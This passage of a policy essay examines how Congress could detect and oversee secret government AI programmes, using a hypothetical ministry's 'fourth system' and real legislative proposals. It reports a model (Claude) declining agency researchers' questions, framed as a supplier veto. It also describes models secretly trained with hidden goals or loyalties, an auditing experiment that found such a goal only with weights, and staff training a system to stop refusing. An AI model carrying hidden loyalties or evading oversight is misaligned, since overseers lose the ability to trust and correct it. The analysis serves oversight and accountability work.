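The opposing view is that a company's restrictions amount to an unelected veto. Voters can't replace a company's board as they can a president, and the company might change its terms for commercial reasons or after a change of owner. The Pentagon told the appeals court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The court found the concern reasonable. Herbert Smith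 Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

The veto argument is a strong reason to deny a supplier the power to switch off a system during an operation. It is a much weaker reason to stop the supplier from telling Congress what the government asked it to build, because a company can report a request without being able to disable anything. NSPM-11 removes the power to disable, but its public text does not forbid companies from speaking to legislators.

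### The November order on contractors

An executive order of 20 November 2026 makes such reports riskier. It requires federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House and the relevant agency about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. Contractors and subcontractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some internal communications confidential. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reported that a company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones. The order came weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress.

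The White House argues that agencies cannot share sensitive information with contractors unless it stays confidential. According to CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*, presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to resist Congress, but the privilege is far from absolute, and disputes over it can lead to long legal fights. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government contracting quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, considers Trump's executive order clearly unconstitutional.

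Tillipman also points out that the law protects people from reprisals for disclosing misconduct to Congress, but does not protect a contractor from losing work because it answered a congressional request. If a committee asked the fourth system's supplier about an unusual order, the supplier would have to alert the White House. The programme's managers could then learn what the committee suspected before it received an answer.

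### Fewer people to report

If AI systems take over research and testing, fewer people will know enough to report a secret programme. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warned of this among government staff in general. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI development, because models are getting better at software engineering and AI research. Neither group has measured the effect on whistleblowing.

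Replacing staff with software reduces the risk of a leak less when many other people know the secret. By a rough calculation using the highest leak rate in Grimes's model, if software replaced thirty of the fourth system's forty staff, the chance of a leak within ten years would fall from about 9% to 2%. If 200 people knew, removing the same thirty would lower it only from 38% to about 33%. Baker and colleagues also expect some people, including managers, data-centre workers and those who oversee the AI systems, to remain even if software can do all the engineering.

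The calculation treats all these people as equally useful witnesses, but the thirty would include most of those who understand the system. An electrician could report an undeclared server room and an auditor could report a strange invoice, but neither could easily explain that the system had broken into a network it was supposed to leave alone, or that a manager had removed the result from a briefing.

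Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems that replace human engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but the people who arranged that would be potential witnesses. The Pentagon has already asked for models that rarely refuse, so a military customer would probably resist buying one that might also report violations.

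## Proposed duties to disclose government AI and seek approval

None of the main American proposals for disclosing AI work would by itself expose the invented ministry's secret tests. Some apply only when an agency wants to use a system, others only when a company builds one, and nearly all rely on somebody admitting that the system exists. Several would still make the ministry's silence clearly illegal. A bill pending in the Senate would require intelligence agencies to report some systems up to a year before using them.

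### Approval by Congress

Cullen O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) proposes that the executive branch get Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. O'Keefe is research director of the Institute for Law & AI and co-wrote the research agenda that warned of disappearing whistleblowers.

O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants have reasons to resist an unlawful order, because they have their own values, must uphold the Constitution and lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI system built to obey would have none of these reasons, and one system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The Senate confirms only senior officials because it has no time to vet everyone else. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, O'Keefe reasons, their design would matter at least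 as much as the choice of department head.

Congress could instead write detailed rules in advance, and O'Keefe's plan allows some firm rules. But legislators cannot foresee every design choice, and a capable system could exploit gaps in the rules without breaking them. It is easier to judge a particular system from its description and test results. Senators do something similar at confirmation hearings, where they assess a nominee's character without a legal definition of good character.

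The procedure would have four steps:

1. Congress names certain "Protected Use Cases" and bans AI from them by default.
2. Agencies develop and test prototypes for these uses, which the law permits in advance and funds generously.
3. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards and test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes are allowed.
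4. After negotiation, Congress passes an ordinary law permitting that deployment and no other.

Candidates for the list include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines intelligence, purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to look for crimes, then obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might find thousands of real offences, but a government could use it against opponents and ignore offences by allies. Selective prosecution is hard for defendants to prove. Narrow AI systems and the work of many agencies would probably be exempt.

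### The exemption for testing

Under this scheme, officials would need Congress's approval to use the fourth system to pick suspects out of police files. Officials who wilfully used it without approval would face civil and criminal penalties, as would any supplier who wilfully helped them. But the closed tests would be lawful, because the law would permit testing in advance. O'Keefe expects agencies to brief committees during development and ask which tests they want, since agencies will need their votes later. A ministry that never meant to ask for approval would have no such reason to brief them. It could also keep developing the system's hacking ability for use abroad unless Congress added foreign operations to the list.

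O'Keefe accepts that Congress would have to define "testing and development" carefully to prevent abuse, but thinks the drafting is manageable. For example, the definition might bar investigators from seeing the results of tests on real case files. Congress could also require agencies to send a committee a short classified notice before any testing. The forty staff's first test would be unlawful without that notice. Intelligence agencies already have to give notice before setting up a controlled access programme, so they could not easily call the idea unworkable.

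The penalties might deter officials less than they seem to. They are modeled on those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Prosecutors have apparently never brought a criminal case under that act, and they work for the same executive as the officials they would charge. A later administration could prosecute, unless the president had already issued pardons. Suppliers may be easier to deter. A company's lawyers could ask to see the law approving a deployment, and a ministry that had no such law would have to find another supplier or claim it was still testing.

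### Secrecy, speed and the president's veto

O'Keefe's proposal only partly solves the problem of classified systems. Cleared congressional staff would examine these systems on secure computers, but Congress would still have to pass a law to approve them. Congress could describe the system in a classified annex, as it does with intelligence spending, but most members would then probably vote without reading the description. The public would at least learn that Congress had approved something.

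Congress also moves more slowly than AI companies, which replace their best models within months. The annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential, was still unfinished in early December 2026. Under the proposal, an approval could list the changes an agency may make on its own, such as security fixes, and forbid others, such as adapting the system for riskier uses. Replacing the underlying model is harder to address. If agencies could do that freely, the test results Congress had reviewed would soon be out of date. If they needed a new law each time, they might have to use an older and less reliable model for a year.

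O'Keefe thinks the most compelling objection is that a polarised, unpopular Congress would have to judge technical safety claims, and that gridlock could deprive agencies of useful tools. He replies that transforming the executive with AI would be disastrous without more aggressive oversight. Detailed control also has precedent, since early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations. This precedent is a better answer to the objection that Congress shouldn't decide such details than to the worry about gridlock.

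Each later approval would be an ordinary law, so the scheme avoids the defect that the Supreme Court found in 1983, when it ruled that one chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself. But ordinary laws can be hard to pass, and a president might also veto the original ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the midterm elections. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so with full attendance Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Adding the ban to a defence bill that the president wants would probably be easier than overriding a veto.

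### Disclosure rules written for companies

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, wants disclosure to begin well before deployment. Its paper *Under the Radar* argues that only AI companies' own staff can use the best models, and estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the best public models. The access period in Executive Order 14409 applies to models that companies plan to release. The June export controls named two Anthropic models, so they did not cover a successor that reportedly finished training later that month. The institute adds that the government has no insight into some leading developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, because they have never released a model.

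It offers three options:

- The agencies running the voluntary testing framework could interpret it as covering these undisclosed models.
- The president could require top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their undisclosed models' benchmark scores, computing use and security weaknesses. The president could make these reports voluntary or compulsory.

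In each case, the duty would begin when a model matched or beat the company's best existing model on the government's classified cyber tests, "no matter the stage of development". A company could not avoid it by slightly altering a model or claiming it did not plan to release that version. The America First Policy Institute does not specify a penalty for companies that fail to comply.

This trigger could work well if the state were the developer. The fourth system would probably beat the ministry's translator, search tool and scheduling program at hacking from its first test, even if its training had used little compute. If it also met the government's threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, the ministry would have to disclose it. The ministry would not have to disclose a version that only picked individuals out of bulk data, because the tests measure only cyber skills.

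But all three options send the information to executive agencies, so if the NSA had built the system, it would be notifying itself. Congress would have to name a recipient outside the president's control, such as the intelligence committees or an auditor. It would also need a different sanction, since the threat of losing federal contracts or export licences would not deter an agency. The institute's concern about theft applies equally to governments, because a spy could steal a secret government model that the country's own cyber defenders had never seen.

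Rules based on a developer's size would work less well. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The framework behind it covers developers of very large models only if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The ministry sells nothing and might spend $20 million a year on the fourth system. Even a government project large enough to meet the spending test would report to another part of the executive, the Commerce Department, and only that department could ask a federal judge to halt a model.

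### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress has already ordered the executive to write testing rules for its own AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several, including some for the intelligence agencies:

- Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI during development and purchase, with testing procedures and performance standards.
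- Section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all AI the department uses.
- Section 1534 sets up a task force to provide "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for training and experimenting with AI, and to set common requirements for them.
- Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common AI uses in the intelligence agencies, covering safety and lawfulness among other qualities.

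Section 1533 covers development, which many AI laws leave out. But as the Congressional Research Service describes them, these four provisions require officials to write standards, and do not give Congress a list of systems or let outsiders test any of them. If the Pentagon ran the fourth system without the required tests, it would break its own framework, but only people inside the department could notice. The sandboxes would help more if Congress required agencies to do all their AI training in them, because auditors would then have fewer places to inspect.

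Section 1507 of the act also forbids the defence secretary to eliminate certain cyber red teams, which attack the military's own systems to find weaknesses, without first giving Congress a certification. Under a similar rule for AI testers, Congress would learn before an agency disbanded the teams most likely to object to a secret system.

### Advance reports in the 2027 intelligence bill

Section 705 of the U.S. Senate intelligence bill comes closest to covering the secret tests. It would require the director of national intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every 180 days after that until October 2032. The report would describe each "novel use" of AI that an intelligence agency is considering for the following year, including the hardware, purpose, risks, tests already done and tests still needed.

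A use is novel if the agency's inventory of AI uses has never included the capability, if the use breaks a restriction in that inventory, or if executive policy classes it as high-impact. An intelligence service that planned to use the fourth system would have to report it because it was missing from the inventory. The high-impact criterion is weaker because the executive decides what counts as high-impact.

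The timing leaves two gaps. A service that was only experimenting with a system and had no plan to use it within a year would have nothing to report. A quick project could also go from selection to use between reports. If a service chose a new system the day after one report, adapted a model in a week and began using it a month later, the next report would come nearly five months after that. By then the service would already be using the system, but section 705 covers uses under consideration. Congress could close the second gap by requiring notice within a few days of each decision.

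Section 705 states no penalty. But leaving the fourth system out of a required report could count as wilfully withholding facts from Congress, which an employee can report as an "urgent concern". That would give a tester a much stronger basis for a complaint than a disagreement about policy. The duty applies only to intelligence agencies, however, so it would not cover an ordinary interior ministry.

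Two related sections are narrower. Section 702 would have the director review every intelligence workflow in which AI informs lethal targeting and tell the committees which tools agencies use and how much autonomy those tools have. Section 703 would create a process for checking whether agencies' AI tests keep up with the systems they evaluate. The intelligence community's chief AI officer would run this process under existing access rules, so a programme's managers might still be able to deny that officer access.

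The House intelligence committee had approved its own bill by July 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would bar agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees and give the intelligence community's inspector general more investigative powers. The bill would reveal more about the fourth system if an accurate but vague budget heading, such as "data analysis", counted as concealment.

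Neither intelligence bill is known to have become law by early December. Congress passed some of the previous year's intelligence provisions as part of the defence act and could do so again. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, reviewed the versions of the 2027 defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. Negotiators were still working on a final text in December, and Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to add limits on chip exports.

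Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon was seeking purchasing powers from Congress for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Legislators could make disclosure of the command's AI projects a condition of granting those powers. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January.

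### Staff and auditors whom the executive does not control

Members of Congress would need help to understand these reports. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, partly modelled on the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. CAIRO would have separate majority and minority staff and a shared nonpartisan group, so that each party could get advice it trusted. Its experts would run some tests themselves and check the testing methods of agencies and outside evaluators. Members could try prototypes in a secure setting, and cleared staff would assess classified proposals.

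Such staff would not find the fourth system, because they would examine only what the executive submitted. After a tip, though, they could tell a committee whether the ministry's tests were any good. They could also have given Senator Rockefeller the technical advice he lacked after his 2003 surveillance briefing, if the law had allowed them access to programmes normally limited to a few leaders.

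Congress has not settled who would lead this work. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, declined to rule out a special AI panel, while some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures through members' contacts in industry and intelligence. As an informal group, the caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so officials could decline to answer its questions.

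Another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, warns in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* that a model could be secretly trained to favour a particular official or organisation. Executive agencies have good reason to check models for a foreign state's influence, but little reason to check for their own. The foundation wants Congress to give an independent evaluator, either the GAO or a new body, legal authority to test models used in government. The evaluator would report to Congress and publish its findings where possible.

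What an evaluator finds would depend heavily on how much access it gets. In an experiment that the Foundation for American Innovation describes, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights (its parameters) and training data, and a team that could only send the model questions failed. The ministry could likewise let an auditor chat with the fourth system without revealing what the adaptation had added, but an auditor with the training data would immediately see the police and intelligence files. Congress would have to override the 2011 directive for agencies to withhold much of this material from the GAO.

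An evaluator with full access could also press suppliers to change how their models behave. The foundation sees this danger in testing by the executive branch, but the danger would remain if Congress controlled the tests. Even a fully independent evaluator would miss the fourth system if agencies decided which models it could see. To expose the secret tests, the evaluator would need the right to search agencies' computers for undeclared models.

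### Logs and built-in refusals

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send committees real-time updates, report wrongdoing to Congress or comply automatically with subpoenas. These are open research questions, but engineers already know how to build a log that reveals later tampering. Each time someone uses or changes an AI system, a program adds an entry and calculates

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

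where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Because each hash depends on the one before, altering or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If an agency sends daily hashes to an outside auditor, as it could for its data-centre records, the latest one is therefore enough to expose any later change to the log.

If the forty staff never connected a system to the log, there would be no entries to check. Congress could deal with this by making it unlawful to run any government AI system without a log. Data-centre staff may not know what a computer is for or whether anyone has told the intelligence committees about it, but they could see that it had no log and report that alone as a violation.

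Section 703 of the U.S. Senate bill is more cautious. It would have the director of national intelligence consider rules for logging the actions of agentic AI, meaning systems that choose and carry out steps themselves, but it would not require the logs to go to Congress. It excludes systems that only give advice, so it would cover the fourth system's hacking but not its lists of names. It also suggests that a department using intelligence files in an agentic system should document the system for the agency that controls the files. If the director adopted that rule, the ministry would have to tell at least one other agency about the fourth system.

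Another idea is to design AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether military AI should have legal limits that commanders cannot easily override, and whether an enemy could exploit them. An enemy might disguise a lawful target as a hospital so that the system refused to attack it. Refusals would do little about the ministry's closed tests. Many testing laws exempt such work, so the system might have no unlawful order to refuse. Where a law did require notice, the system could not tell from a prompt whether the ministry had sent it. The staff could also train the system to stop refusing, although a law against doing so would give them another reason to hesitate.

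### Enforcing a duty to disclose

The table shows how the proposals would apply if an American agency ran the fourth system.

| Proposal | Who tells whom | When | Sanction | Effect on the secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval law | The president tells Congress | Before deployment in a protected use | Civil and criminal penalties | None, because testing is permitted in advance |
| Company disclosure options | Companies tell executive agencies | When a model matches the company's best, or in regular reports | None named | None, unless Congress extends them to agencies |
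| Pentagon assessment framework (in force) | No report on individual systems described | During development and purchase | None described | Could put skipped tests in breach of internal rules |
| Section 705 reports | The director of national intelligence tells the intelligence committees | Every 180 days, for uses considered for the next year | None stated | Makes silence unlawful if an intelligence agency plans to use the system |
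| Independent evaluator | Agencies open their models to the GAO or a new body | While the government uses the model | None named | Exposes them only if it can search for undeclared models |
| Compulsory tamper-evident logs | Agencies send hashes to an auditor | Daily | Up to Congress | Makes unlogged tests unlawful and easier for insiders to recognise |
| Built-in refusals | Nobody, unless the system also reports | When someone gives an order | Up to Congress | Little |

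Unlike a hearing, a fixed reporting date does not require Congress to suspect anything first. It would also leave the executive less room to refuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that in November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, told agencies to get approval from two White House offices before agreeing to appear before Congress. An agency can delay its answer to an invitation for months, but it plainly breaks the law if it misses a report's legal deadline. Presidents could still claim that the Constitution lets them withhold some of the report's contents.

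Congress could enforce the deadline by withholding money, particularly from large projects. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 1.2 gigawatts of computing power, six times what the illustrative frontier training run needed. The administration sought the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority outside the annual budget bills. Defense Daily reported in December that this route no longer appeared viable. If the administration has to request the money in annual bills instead, Congress could release each year's funding only after an auditor had checked a list of the models that agencies trained with the previous year's. The condition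 would not affect a ministry adapting a commercial model on a thousand chips, because it would not need that money.
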